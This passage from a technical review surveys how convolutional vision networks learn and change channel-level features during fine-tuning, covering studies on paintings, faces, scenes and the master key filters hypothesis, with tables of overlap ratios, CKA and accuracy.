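Zhou and colleagues trained the Places205 network three more times from different random weights. All three reached about 50% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors. Changes to the training procedure had larger effects. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the fifth layer had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and accuracy fell slightly to 49.2%.

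Batch normalisation raised accuracy to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its features during training, so that a concept no longer lines up with one channel. When they randomly rotated the fifth layer of a trained AlexNet, 80% of its distinct detectors disappeared. Accuracy barely changed, with the later layers reaching 51.7% when retrained on the rotated features and 51.9% when retrained on the original ones. A network with batch normalisation can still have many detectors. ResNet-152 uses it throughout and had the most detectors of the five architectures Zhou and colleagues compared, partly because its last layer has many more channels than AlexNet's.

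Two networks with similar counts may still contain different detectors. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Convergent Learning* with four AlexNets trained on ImageNet from different random weights, whose accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. Li and colleagues correlated the channels of two networks over the whole ImageNet validation set to find each channel's best match in the other network.

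In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best-matched channels to about 0.3 for the worst. The average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth, then partly recovered in the fifth. In every layer, some channels had an almost perfect counterpart and others had none. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also captures non-linear relationships, left seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer unchanged.

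A channel without a match in another network may still belong to a set of features that both networks share. Li and colleagues found evidence that the networks share small groups of features but divide them among channels differently. What a single channel detects therefore depends partly on the random weights it started from.

Two neurons can also correlate strongly without detecting the same feature. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, which would correlate because dogs have fur. They looked for specific features instead, and found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, as well as in networks trained on Places365, a later scene dataset. They call this evidence anecdotal. *Curve Detectors* also reports curve-detecting channels in every vision model examined in detail.

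### ImageNet detectors and Places detectors

Curve detectors appear in networks trained on either ImageNet or Places, so they can't depend on ImageNet's particular classes. Object detectors do depend on the training data. ImageNet networks have many channels for dogs, whereas Places networks have more for things found in scenes, such as roads, cars and mountains. Places has no classes named for cars, but recognising a car helps the network identify a street.

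Zhou and colleagues found more distinct detectors in Places networks than in ImageNet networks of the same architecture. Their explanation is that a scene consists of many objects, so detecting them separately is useful. Their counting method probably widens the gap. Twenty channels all labelled "dog" count as one distinct detector, so finer distinctions between dogs add little to an ImageNet network's score.

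Having more object detectors doesn't guarantee better features for a new task. On some collections of object photographs, a classifier was more accurate with features from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet than with features from one trained on Places, even though the Places network had more object detectors.

The features a network learns depend on its training task as well as on the subject of the photographs. Zhou and colleagues examined AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from images or predicting the sound that accompanies a scene. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to greyscale images had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

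## Which layers does fine-tuning on a narrow domain change?

A network pretrained on ImageNet has edge detectors in its early layers and detectors for things like wheels and dog heads in its later layers. Fine-tuning can adjust all of them, but in most experiments the late layers change much more than the early ones. Gonthier and colleagues found this pattern in networks fine-tuned on paintings, using visualisations of single channels and measurements of whole layers.

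### Changes by depth in a network fine-tuned on paintings

Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned InceptionV1 to sort the 80,000 artworks of RASTA into 25 styles, such as Impressionism, Pop Art and ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints). Both the images and the task differed from ImageNet's, because the network had to classify styles rather than objects. Training could change every layer, and the researchers kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set.

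In the early layers, the optimised images looked almost the same before and after fine-tuning. In the middle layers, some channels came to detect things common in paintings. One responded to red and blue drapery and another to blue mountains, while a third changed from a flower-like pattern to a house pediment. The maximal activation images matched the optimised ones, showing figures in blue dresses (often the Virgin Mary), blue mountains, and buildings drawn in perspective.

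Other middle channels changed little. One already detected arches in the ImageNet network, and many of the paintings that activated it most showed buildings. After fine-tuning it responded to larger arches, and 46 of its top 100 paintings were the same as before. Gonthier and colleagues warn that some channels hardly changed and that others were impossible to interpret at either stage. They don't count the channels in each group, so it is unclear how typical the drapery and pediment detectors are.

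Late channels grouped paintings of the same style, but their optimised images were hard to interpret, so someone who saw only those images could easily have missed that the channels had specialised. The clearest case is channel 92 in one branch of mixed5b, the last module, described in Gonthier's doctoral defence slides, *Transfer Learning of Convolutional Neural Networks for Texture Synthesis and Visual Recognition* (2021). Before fine-tuning, the three most common styles among its top 100 images were Realism (17%), Post-Impressionism (10%) and Neoclassicism (10%). Afterwards, 82% of the images were ukiyo-e prints, 14% Northern Renaissance and 3% Early Renaissance, which gives a normalised class entropy of only 0.18. Another late channel grouped Early Renaissance, High Renaissance and Mannerist works, three styles that networks often confuse. Its optimised image showed what might be a green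 tree against a blue sky, with some drapery, but nothing distinctively Renaissance.

Linear CKA between the pretrained and fine-tuned networks decreases with depth and averages 0.77. The overlap ratio also falls steadily from early to late layers, for both the top 100 and the top 1,000 paintings. Average class entropy begins to fall about halfway through the network.

These trends don't prove that training changed the late filters most. A channel in mixed5b inherits the changes of all the earlier layers, so CKA and overlap could fall with depth even if every layer's weights had changed by the same amount. Comparing the weights layer by layer would help separate a layer's own changes from inherited ones, but Gonthier and colleagues report only an average over all layers. CKA can also drop in late layers just because the classes have moved apart.

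A late channel can start responding to woodblock prints because its own weights changed or because earlier layers did. For someone using published pictures of ImageNet channels, the channel has changed in either case. An engineer who wants to freeze some layers needs to know whether the channel's own weights had to change.

### One channel in ten fine-tuning runs

Gonthier and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with five groups of settings, A to E, and ran each twice. The settings differed in the learning rates and in the use of deep supervision, which attaches extra classifiers to some intermediate layers during training. Gonthier's slides give the overlap ratio of channel 52 among the 3 × 3 filters of mixed4d for all ten runs:

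| Setting | Learning rate, new last layer | Learning rate, other layers | Deep supervision | Overlap, run 1 | Overlap, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.001 | No | 18% | 24% |
| B | 0.001 | 0.0001 | No | 34% | 42% |
| C | 0.001 | 0.001 | No | 22% | 8% |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0001 | Yes | 10% | 13% |
| E | 0.001 | 0.001 | Yes | 2% | 3% |

Settings B to E test two learning rates for the pretrained layers, each with and without deep supervision. Raising the rate tenfold cut the average overlap from 38% to 15% without deep supervision, and from 11.5% to 2.5% with it. Deep supervision reduced the overlap at both rates, which makes sense for a channel in the middle of the network. In the original InceptionV1, the extra classifiers read the outputs of modules 4a and 4d, so if Gonthier and colleagues kept those positions, one classifier read channel 52 directly. The table covers a single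 channel with two runs per setting, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, after training on the same 70,000 paintings, the channel kept between 2% and 42% of its strongest images, depending on the training settings.

The two runs with setting A had similar overlaps, 18% and 24%, but the channel responded only to buildings after one run and to buildings and colourful flowers after the other. These two runs differed only in the random weights of the new last layer and the order of the training images. In the second run with setting E, the channel responded only to black-and-white images.

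A pair of pictures from before and after fine-tuning therefore shows the outcome of only one run. It is good evidence that a channel can become a building detector, but poor evidence that training on paintings consistently turns it into one. The study's public image collection, hosted by Télécom Paris, has pairs for every channel of several layers, but all the fine-tuned pictures come from the first run with setting A. To support a claim about a particular channel, the same change would need to appear in several runs.

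Claims about whole layers are safer than claims about individual channels. By CKA, the fine-tuned networks were more similar to one another than to the pretrained network, even though individual channels differed. Measured by weights, however, the first network trained with setting A ended almost as far from its twin (an average distance of 1.23) as from the pretrained network (1.26). If the twin had moved equally far in an unrelated direction, the two would be about 1.26 × √2 = 1.78 apart, so the runs seem to have moved partly in the same direction.

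In the summary of a 2020 talk on this work, Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal noted that classifiers can perform equally well with different hidden representations, which may or may not be specific to art.

### Small collections, large collections, and one after the other

Gonthier and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on two much smaller art collections. IconArt has 5,955 paintings with seven labels, such as angel, Saint Sebastian and the crucifixion. The Paintings dataset has 8,629 British paintings with ten labels for common objects, such as plane, sheep and train. About half of each collection served as the test set. In some experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the network on RASTA first and then on one of the small sets:

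| Fine-tuned on | Mean CKA with the ImageNet network | Mean weight distance from it |
|---|---|---|
| IconArt | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Paintings | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| RASTA | 0.77 | 1.26 |
| RASTA, then IconArt | 0.73 | 1.61 |
| RASTA, then Paintings | 0.76 | 1.67 |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand paintings thus left the network close to its ImageNet state, while fine-tuning on RASTA moved its weights about nine times as far. The most obvious explanation is the amount of data, partly because one pass through RASTA contains more than twenty times as many images as one through the IconArt training set. The change of task may have contributed too, because on IconArt and Paintings the network learns to classify what a picture shows, as it does on ImageNet, whereas on RASTA it learns to classify style. The probe images also differed, since the CKA scores for the small collections come from their own test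 sets.

Fine-tuning on IconArt moved the ImageNet weights by 0.14 but the RASTA network's weights by 0.78, more than five times as much. Both networks were fine-tuned on the same paintings, which suggests that the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Gonthier and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the runs lasted for different numbers of passes through the data, because the researchers kept whichever version had the lowest validation error.

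The double fine-tuning gave the best results on both small collections. The scores below are mean average precision, which measures how high a classifier ranks the images that have a given label, averaged over the labels. The frozen columns give the results without fine-tuning.

| Starting network | Paintings, frozen | Paintings, fine-tuned | IconArt, frozen | IconArt, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
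| ImageNet | 56.0% | 64.8% | 53.2% | 59.2% |
| ImageNet, then RASTA | 52.4% | 65.6% | 54.4% | 67.4% |

The extra step added 8.2 points on IconArt but only 0.8 on Paintings, a gain small enough that it could be random variation between runs. ImageNet has classes for planes, sheep and trains, but none for angels or the crucifixion, so IconArt had more to gain from features learned on art. Fine-tuning on RASTA lowered the score on Paintings by 3.6 points when the features were then frozen. Learning to recognise styles may have weakened some of the features that identify objects, although further fine-tuning made up for the loss.

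The optimised images give some idea of which features carried over from RASTA to IconArt. A nudity detector that the network had developed on RASTA remained useful for IconArt, although RASTA has no nudity class. A blue-drapery detector became more selective, and it did not appear when the network was fine-tuned on IconArt directly after ImageNet pretraining. A detector for trees against a blue sky came to detect something else.

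*TLDChoiceNet* (2026) also finds that weights move less during fine-tuning, and CKA stays higher, when the pretraining dataset resembles the target. Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues criticised the painting study for relying on one architecture and tested VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They found that features departed from their pretrained state earlier in training when the target was unlike ImageNet. However, the dataset least like ImageNet, fruits on an artificial white background, was also the only one they trained with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.0001. A learning-rate difference of that size had a large effect on channel 52 in the painting study, so the higher rate may explain some of the change.

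### Testing whether features are general by freezing them

Measuring how much a layer changes does not show whether the change was necessary. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) investigated this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* by preventing layers from changing. They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into halves A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on each half.

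They then copied the first *n* layers of network A into a new network and froze them. The remaining layers started from random weights and trained on B. If the new network performed as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough to serve both tasks. If it did worse, the copied features might be specific to A. They repeated this for every *n* from 1 to 7, with four random splits of the classes.

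As a control, Yosinski and colleagues also copied the first *n* layers of network B, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. The frozen features suited the task, because the network had learned them on it, but accuracy still dropped when the researchers froze the first three to six layers, with the largest drops at four and five. They attribute this to fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and training the upper layers alone could not restore the match.

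"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" (Yosinski et al., 2014) froze the early layers of a network trained on task A and trained new layers above them on task B. A control did the same with frozen layers from a network trained on B, which made it possible to separate two causes of lost accuracy. Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B almost perfectly. When the first three to five layers were frozen, accuracy fell mainly because co-adapted layers had been separated. With six or seven frozen, it fell mainly because the features were specific to A.

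The loss in accuracy also depended on how different the tasks were. A second experiment split ImageNet into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural ones. By the seventh layer, transferring frozen layers between these two groups reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 points between random halves of ImageNet.

Even features from the wrong half were much better than random ones. With frozen random weights, accuracy dropped quickly over the first two layers and was near chance from the third onwards. The error of the network with three random layers never fell during training, so Yosinski and colleagues caution that other training settings might do much better.

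Training the copied layers as well eliminated the losses in accuracy. Networks that started with features from A outperformed those trained only on B, by 1.6 percentage points on average and by 2.1 when they kept at least five layers. Longer training can't explain the gain, since networks that started with features from B and trained for just as long did not improve similarly. Some effect of the original classes remained after 450,000 further training steps.

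These results fit the painting study well. Early layers are general enough to need little change, while late layers have features that are tied to the old classes and that fine-tuning replaces. This was the standard account for about a decade.

### The master key filters hypothesis

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues argued that deep filters are general too. Most of their experiments use depthwise separable networks, which split an ordinary convolution into two steps. In an ordinary convolution, each filter has a grid of weights for every input channel (144 grids for channel 52 in mixed4d). A whole depthwise layer has only one grid per input channel, and it does not combine the channels. A pointwise layer then mixes them with 1 × 1 filters, which look at one position at a time.

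For *C* channels and *k* × *k* grids, the number of weights is

$$\underbrace{k^2C^2}_{\text{ordinary}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{k^2C}_{\text{depthwise}}+\underbrace{C^2}_{\text{pointwise}}$$

With 384 channels and 7 × 7 grids, the depthwise filters have 18,816 weights and the pointwise layer has 147,456, so the spatial patterns account for only 11% of the total.

Babaiee and colleagues repeated the man-made and natural split with ConvNeXt, a modern depthwise separable network. They copied the depthwise filters of every layer from a network trained on man-made things, froze them, and trained the rest on natural ones. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as without transfer. It was still 86.2% when they shuffled the filters at random across layers, and 86.9% when they repeated only the first three layers' filters throughout the network.

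They also swapped filters between networks trained on food, sketches, pets, flowers and two collections of small photographs. On the pet photographs, frozen filters learned from pets gave an accuracy of 52.4%, compared with 61.9% for filters learned from food and 63.9% for those learned from sketches. Filters learned from larger collections generally worked better, whatever the images depicted. This is hard to explain if deep spatial filters are tuned to particular objects.

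A follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025), selected eight 7 × 7 patterns and approximated every depthwise filter by a scaled and shifted copy of one of them. Replacing nearly 50,000 filters this way in the largest ConvNeXt V2 network, without retraining, lowered ImageNet accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8%. With eight random patterns instead, accuracy was about 0.1%. A smaller version trained from scratch with the eight selected patterns frozen reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for the same network with ordinary filters.

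The patterns are simple: a blurred spot, a spot with a slightly negative surround, and several differences between neighbouring positions. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced them with idealised mathematical versions built from Gaussian smoothing and differences, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### What the freezing experiments and the painting study each measure

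A depthwise filter can be general even when its channel detects something specific. Suppose one middle channel detects brickwork and another detects feathers. A filter that subtracts the left side from the right would find the edge of a wall in the first and the edge of a wing in the second, and the two outputs would have very different optimised images and top 100s. What a deep channel detects depends largely on how the pointwise layers mix the channels beneath it, and in these experiments the pointwise layers were trained on the new task.

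*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) supports this reading. It finds that the main spatial patterns of learned filters are similar across datasets and depths, even in networks trained on random labels, and concludes that most learning takes place along the channel dimensions. Fine-tuning could therefore turn a flower detector into a pediment detector while barely altering the spatial patterns of its filters. The change would show up in pictures and overlap ratios but not in a test of the depthwise filters.

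Babaiee and colleagues tried to test channel mixing directly by freezing the pointwise layers instead. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the frozen layers came from a network trained on the same images, for example from 87.6% to 63.6% on food. They suspect that fragile co-adaptation between layers caused the drop, as in the control experiment of Yosinski and colleagues. The experiment therefore can't show whether pointwise layers are general or specific.

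Their result for ResNet-50 challenges the 2014 account more directly, because this network uses ordinary convolutions, which include the mixing. When Babaiee and colleagues transferred 49 convolutional layers from man-made to natural classes and froze them all, the network kept 92.5% of its accuracy. The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, closer to what the 2014 network kept. Babaiee and colleagues argue that if specialisation were a general property of late layers, the deeper and more accurate networks should show more of it. At least part of the loss that Yosinski and colleagues measured probably came from their particular network and training method.

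Both halves of this test consist of ImageNet photographs, however, and paintings differ more from these photographs than the two halves differ from each other. On the paintings in RASTA, InceptionV1 with frozen ImageNet features reached only about 56% of its accuracy after fine-tuning. This loss is much larger than the one for ResNet-50, although the older network and the small classifier may account for part of it.

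Babaiee and colleagues also reversed the experiment on ResNet-18, freezing layers from the end of the network backwards and retraining the early ones. They say that the reasoning used in 2014 would lead from this result to the conclusion that late layers are general and early layers specific. The result likely arises because trainable early layers can adjust the signals they send to the frozen ones. Freezing a layer measures how well the other layers can compensate for it, which depends on what they can learn during retraining.

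A layer can do well in a freezing test and still change during fine-tuning. The arch detector might have worked for paintings unchanged, but fine-tuning could still adjust it. Conversely, the co-adaptation result shows that freezing features can reduce performance even when they suit the task perfectly. The depth trend in the painting study and the generality of deep spatial filters can therefore both be true.

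### When early layers change too

Fine-tuning sometimes changes the early layers too. Gonthier and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Yin and colleagues, who fine-tuned a network on almost monochrome drawings and found that the early filters had changed. Gonthier and colleagues suggest that paintings are statistically closer to photographs than drawings are. This agrees with the finding that first-layer filters depend mainly on the statistics of small patches. Patches of oil paintings and photographs both have soft gradients and correlated colours, whereas a patch of a line drawing is mostly blank paper with a few sharp strokes.

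Babaiee and colleagues found that frozen depthwise filters from ImageNet gave an accuracy on sketches 0.5 points higher than frozen depthwise filters learned from sketches. They froze only these filters, so the result doesn't show that every early layer can stay unchanged. ConvNeXt's first layer, an ordinary convolution that reads the red, green and blue values, could still adapt to images without colour. Szabó and colleagues found that early channels fine-tuned on faces changed mainly in colour.

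Which layers change also depends on the network's earlier training. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) compares vision transformers before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Deeper layers generally changed more, as in convolutional networks. But in models pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images, or on OpenAI's internal data, the earlier layers also changed unusually strongly. All the models were fine-tuned on the same images, so the difference must come from their pretraining.

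## What do individual channels turn into during fine-tuning, and how soon?

After fine-tuning, a channel can have the same pattern as before (kept), a slightly different pattern (adjusted) or a new one (repurposed). Several channels can also end up with nearly the same pattern (duplicated). These categories are imprecise. For example, a dog-face detector that comes to detect human faces counts as adjusted if we describe its original feature as "face", but as repurposed if we describe it as "dog".

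### Face patterns after 10 to 60 steps

To see the first changes, Szabó and colleagues fine-tuned their InceptionV1 on CelebA in batches of ten faces. They made optimised images of the same channels after 0, 10, 20, 30, 60, 150, 1,000 and 3,000 steps. Several patterns typical of CelebA faces appeared after 10 to 60 steps, when the network had processed 100 to 600 images, at most 0.3% of the collection.

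ImageNet photographs also contain people, so the network might have had these patterns before fine-tuning. Szabó and colleagues think it didn't, because the faces in ImageNet are on a very different scale and the late channels' optimised images from before fine-tuning rarely resemble those from afterwards. This makes it unlikely that faces were already what activated these channels most. But the channels could still have responded weakly to faces, since an optimised image shows only the strongest response. Measuring their responses to CelebA images at step 0 would show whether they did.

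Batch normalisation may also have contributed. During fine-tuning, its stored averages move from values typical of ImageNet to values typical of faces. This can change what a channel responds to even if no filter has changed. A useful control would be to freeze all weights, run faces through the network and update only the stored averages.

### How far the speed depends on the optimiser

In their main experiments, Szabó and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, and they mention no other setting for the run with small batches. Adam makes the first steps unusually large for weights with small gradients. It changes each weight by

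$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate, *m̂* is a running average of the weight's gradient, *v̂* is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the first step, *m̂* is the gradient itself and *v̂* is its square, so the fraction is almost exactly 1 or −1. Every weight therefore moves by 0.001, however small its gradient. In plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, a weight with a gradient of 0.01 would move by only 0.00001.

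If a weight's gradient stayed the same, Adam would move the weight by 0.01 in 10 steps and by 0.06 in 60. Under a common method of random initialisation, the weights of a filter with 1,296 inputs, like those in mixed4d, have a standard deviation of √(2/1,296) ≈ 0.039. If the pretrained weights are of similar size, 10 steps could change them by about a quarter and 60 steps by more than their own size. The real changes are smaller, because gradients from different batches partly cancel. Still, the optimiser can move weights far enough to make it less surprising that channels change within 60 steps.

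At a learning rate of 0.0001, weights would need 100 to 600 steps to move as far. The finding that faces appear after a few hundred images therefore applies to this training recipe, and Szabó and colleagues did not test others. In the painting study, a tenfold higher learning rate more than halved one channel's overlap ratio, which also suggests that the rate matters.

In *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied ordinary training, without a change of domain. When they trained a VGG-16 with an excessively large learning rate, its channels quickly lost the ability to detect most concepts. When they trained a VGG-16 without dropout, its training accuracy rose rapidly while its channels changed slowly, so training accuracy is a poor guide to how far the channels have developed.

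In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) measured a similar loss of variety in a ResNet-18 trained on scene photographs. They placed channels and concept names in one space and calculated the average distance from each concept to its nearest channel. The distance was 0.38 after normal training and 0.47 after training at a fixed high learning rate, which reached only 3% accuracy.

### Early divergence in three architectures

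Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues followed their three networks from epoch to epoch on three target datasets: AwA2, which contains animals that also occur in ImageNet; 15-Scene, with scenes such as bedrooms, forests and mountains; and Fruits, with single fruits and vegetables on white. The table gives the average distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned feature maps over all epochs, where 0 means no change:

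| Network | Animals | Scenes | Fruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.345 | 0.330 | 0.921 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.436 | 0.576 | 0.796 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.749 |

Most of the change on Fruits seems to have happened in the first epoch. For VGG-19, the distance has a standard deviation of 0.021 across epochs. If *T* values have standard deviation *s*, each lies within *s*√(*T* − 1) of their mean. The paper shows pictures up to epoch 15. If training ended there, this limit is 0.08, so the distance must have been at least 0.84 after the first epoch. For VGG-19 on animals, the same calculation gives a first-epoch distance of at least 0.20, compared with an average of 0.345 across epochs. The distances then kept rising in almost every layer.

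The higher learning rate on Fruits may explain part of the large distances there. Animals and scenes are a fairer comparison because they had the same rate. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 changed more on scenes, as expected if the animal dataset, AwA2, is closer to ImageNet, but VGG-19 changed about equally on both. The domain therefore appears to matter, though less than it would seem from the Fruits distances alone.

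### Kept and adjusted channels

Before the module they call Mixed_3c (3b in the original InceptionV1), Szabó and colleagues mainly saw colour shifts in the face network, while the patterns stayed the same. For example, suppose a first-layer filter has the weights −1, 0, 1 in each row of its red, green and blue slices, so that it detects grey edges. If fine-tuning multiplies the red slice by 1.5 and the blue slice by 0.5, the filter still responds most strongly to an edge in the same direction, but with stronger contrast in red than in blue. A narrower range of colours in the target images could produce this kind of change.

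The changes are larger in deeper layers. In mixed4b, some detectors for parts of animal faces became detectors for parts of human faces, and their visualisations changed only subtly. Many animal faces in ImageNet are about the right size, and these channels already responded to patterns such as a pair of eyes, so fine-tuning could use much of what they had learned.

Szabó and colleagues also found that channels tended to keep their spatial scale during fine-tuning, meaning the distance at which the pattern in an optimised image repeats, even when the pattern changed. This is probably because the scale depends on which earlier channels supply the input, and whether their signals have passed through small or large filters. Fine-tuning would have to redistribute the weights among many inputs to change the scale, whereas a small adjustment can change the pattern at the same scale. Szabó and colleagues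 judged the scale by eye, but one could measure it from the Fourier transform of each image.

The last convolutional layers changed most visibly. In networks trained on ImageNet, the middle layers usually give the clearest pictures, which Szabó and colleagues attribute to the variety of subjects in ImageNet. After fine-tuning on faces, the top layers gave the clearest pictures, and some of these pictures showed whole faces. Their explanation would also fit the painting study, where late channels were hard to interpret. Baroque paintings have no common layout, whereas every CelebA image shows a face, so one layout can recur across the collection.

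The pictures of whole faces could be selectively chosen examples. Szabó and colleagues acknowledge this risk and published about 30,000 pictures so that readers can check. They also show the first four channels of every seventh layer, chosen regardless of how the pictures look. They caution that people tend to make up stories about ambiguous images, and that each picture shows only one aspect of what a channel does.

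### From white dogs to waterfalls

Only one of these studies counts how many channels keep their concept. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet to recognise the scenes in Places365, a collection of 1.6 million photographs. They used Network Dissection to label the 256 channels of its fifth convolutional layer with named concepts before and after. For the channels whose label changed, they looked for a resemblance between the old and new concepts:

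| Outcome | Channels | Share of all 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 139 | 54% |
| New concept with a similar shape | 47 | 18% |
| New concept with a similar texture | 31 | 12% |
| New concept with similar colours | 18 | 7% |
| New concept of a similar object type | 13 | 5% |
| No clear similarity | 8 | 3% |

If a move to a similar type of object counts as a slight change, 13 channels changed slightly and 104 (41%) changed purpose. For example, two dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as pasture and corral. Dog detectors became less useful because Places365 has no dog-breed classes.

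Channel 15 changed more. It first detected white dogs, then its best label changed to "white", "crystalline" (a texture) and finally "waterfall". Perhaps the channel gradually lost its selectivity for dogs but kept responding to white, and training then made it selective for white water. Zhou and colleagues found a similar general response to colour in two other channels. With the usual strict threshold, one detected paintings and the other horses, but with a looser threshold the best label for both was brown. If channel 15 had a similar general response to white, the waterfall detector could have developed from it.

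Channel 15 also shows that a channel's new concept may appear late. Someone comparing the networks halfway through fine-tuning might have classified it as a colour detector. Other channels settle sooner. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a network in the opposite direction, from Places365 to ImageNet, channel 132 switched early from detecting hair to detecting dogs.

In the reverse experiment, from Places365 to ImageNet, 135 of 256 channels (53%) kept their labels, almost the same share as before. Several of the others became dog detectors. The number of distinct object concepts in the layer slowly declined, whereas it fell and then rose in the move from ImageNet to Places365. A loss of named detectors during fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the layer is permanently damaged.

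These counts are inexact. The figure of 139 may overstate how many channels stayed the same, because a channel can keep the label "dog" while coming to respond most strongly to different dogs. It may also be too low, because a label can change when two concepts with similar scores swap ranks. Labelling the channels again after a short period of further training on ImageNet would show how many labels change without a new task.

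The reported similarities need a baseline too. Zhou and colleagues could match concepts by shape, texture, colour or object type, so even unrelated pairs might often have something in common. If they had also paired old and new labels from different channels at random, we could tell whether 8 out of 117 pairs with no clear similarity is unusually few.

A new label also doesn't reveal whether the network uses the change. Park and colleagues developed a test for this, which they applied to changes during a single training run. For the images *X*<sub>c</sub> of class *c*, they calculate

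$$I=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_c:\nabla h(Z(x))\cdot\Delta Z(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_c|}$$

where *Z*(*x*) holds the layer's activations for image *x* at the earlier stage, Δ*Z*(*x*) is the later change in one channel, and *h* converts the layer's activations into a score for the class. A positive product means that a small step in the direction of the channel's change would raise the score. *I* is the share of the class's images for which this happens.

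For the class "bow tie", many of the important changes were towards hands, necks and faces. Park and colleagues then inspected the photographs and found that over 70% showed a person wearing the bow tie. The same test could show whether the change from white dogs to waterfalls helps the network recognise waterfall scenes. The earlier stage in the comparison would have to be taken after fine-tuning began, because the pretrained network has no output for waterfall scenes.

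### Near-duplicate channels on small datasets

Szabó and colleagues also fine-tuned their network separately on 31 breeds of cat and dog (200 images each) and 17 types of flower (80 images each). Validation accuracy was 94% on the animals and 99% on the flowers. In both networks, many late channels produced indistinguishable pictures. The researchers suggest that with small datasets, the late channels do not learn enough different features, so several learn the same one.

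Some repetition is plausible because the last module of InceptionV1 has 1,024 output channels, or about 60 for each type of flower. But CelebA has only 40 attributes, and Szabó and colleagues saw much less duplication there. One reason could be that CelebA has more than 200,000 images, compared with 6,200 of animals and 1,360 of flowers. Another could be that the face network has to make 40 separate decisions about each image, while the flower network chooses one of 17 classes. Training on a random sample of 1,360 faces, with the same 40 attributes, would separate these explanations.

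Similar pictures also don't prove that the channels are similar. Szabó and colleagues mention that the optimisation method could have caused the resemblance, though they think it appears too often and too consistently for that. If two channels detect the same feature, their responses to a varied set of real images should be strongly correlated.

Repeated labels also appear in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, by Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026). They fine-tuned InceptionV3 on ten types of scene, using 3,157 images for training and validation, and labelled the 64 units of a dense layer. These units have no position in the image, so they aren't channels in the convolutional sense. A program chose each unit's label by comparing the annotated objects in images that strongly activated the unit with those in images that barely activated it.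 The researchers then collected Google images for each label and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the test images activated the unit.

Of the 64 labels, 32 met this criterion, and 29 of those also passed a statistical test on further images. Six of the 32 units had the label "snowy_mountain", but they were not equally selective. One responded to 41% of the images collected for other labels, and another to 68%. One of the ten scene classes is snowy mountains, so the repeated label may come from the task rather than from the small amount of data.

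Sen Sarma and colleagues did not compare the units before and after fine-tuning. Standard InceptionV3 has no 64-unit dense layer, so the units in this layer probably started from random weights and were not pretrained on ImageNet. The unit labels therefore show what a network trained on scenes can represent, but not how fine-tuning changed its pretrained channels.

### Channels that respond to the background

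Fine-tuning can also change which part of an image activates a channel. Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues made heatmaps of individual filters by enlarging each feature map and laying it over the input image. For scenes, the early VGG-19 filters they show highlighted similar regions throughout fine-tuning. But in a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Fruits, one filter in layer 25 responded first to the centre of an onion, and its response later shifted towards the white background.

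Another kind of picture, made for the late filters, averages patches from all the images of a class. Each patch is the receptive field of the position where the filter's activation was highest in that image, and patches with stronger activations get more weight. On Fruits, the averages came to include the transition between the object and the white background. For one filter fine-tuned on scenes, the average showed several people after epochs 1, 3 and 5, but a single person later.

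A plain white background can't help distinguish an onion from a raspberry when both have it, but the edge between object and background can, because it shows the object's outline. Some of the filters that seem to have moved to the background may therefore be detecting shape. Placing the same objects on other backgrounds would test this. Comparison with the source network shows that the shift to the background occurred during fine-tuning, although Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues illustrate it with only a few filters.

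Background matters more when it differs between classes. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four ImageNet-pretrained architectures on each of eight datasets of crops, weeds and other plants. They then cut 20 × 20 pixel patches from the corners and centre of the test images, enlarged them and had the networks classify each patch by the class of its source image. Accuracy was above random guessing in six datasets, partly because some classes were more common and a network can beat random guessing by always choosing the most common class. In some datasets, accuracy stayed above random guessing even with balanced classes.

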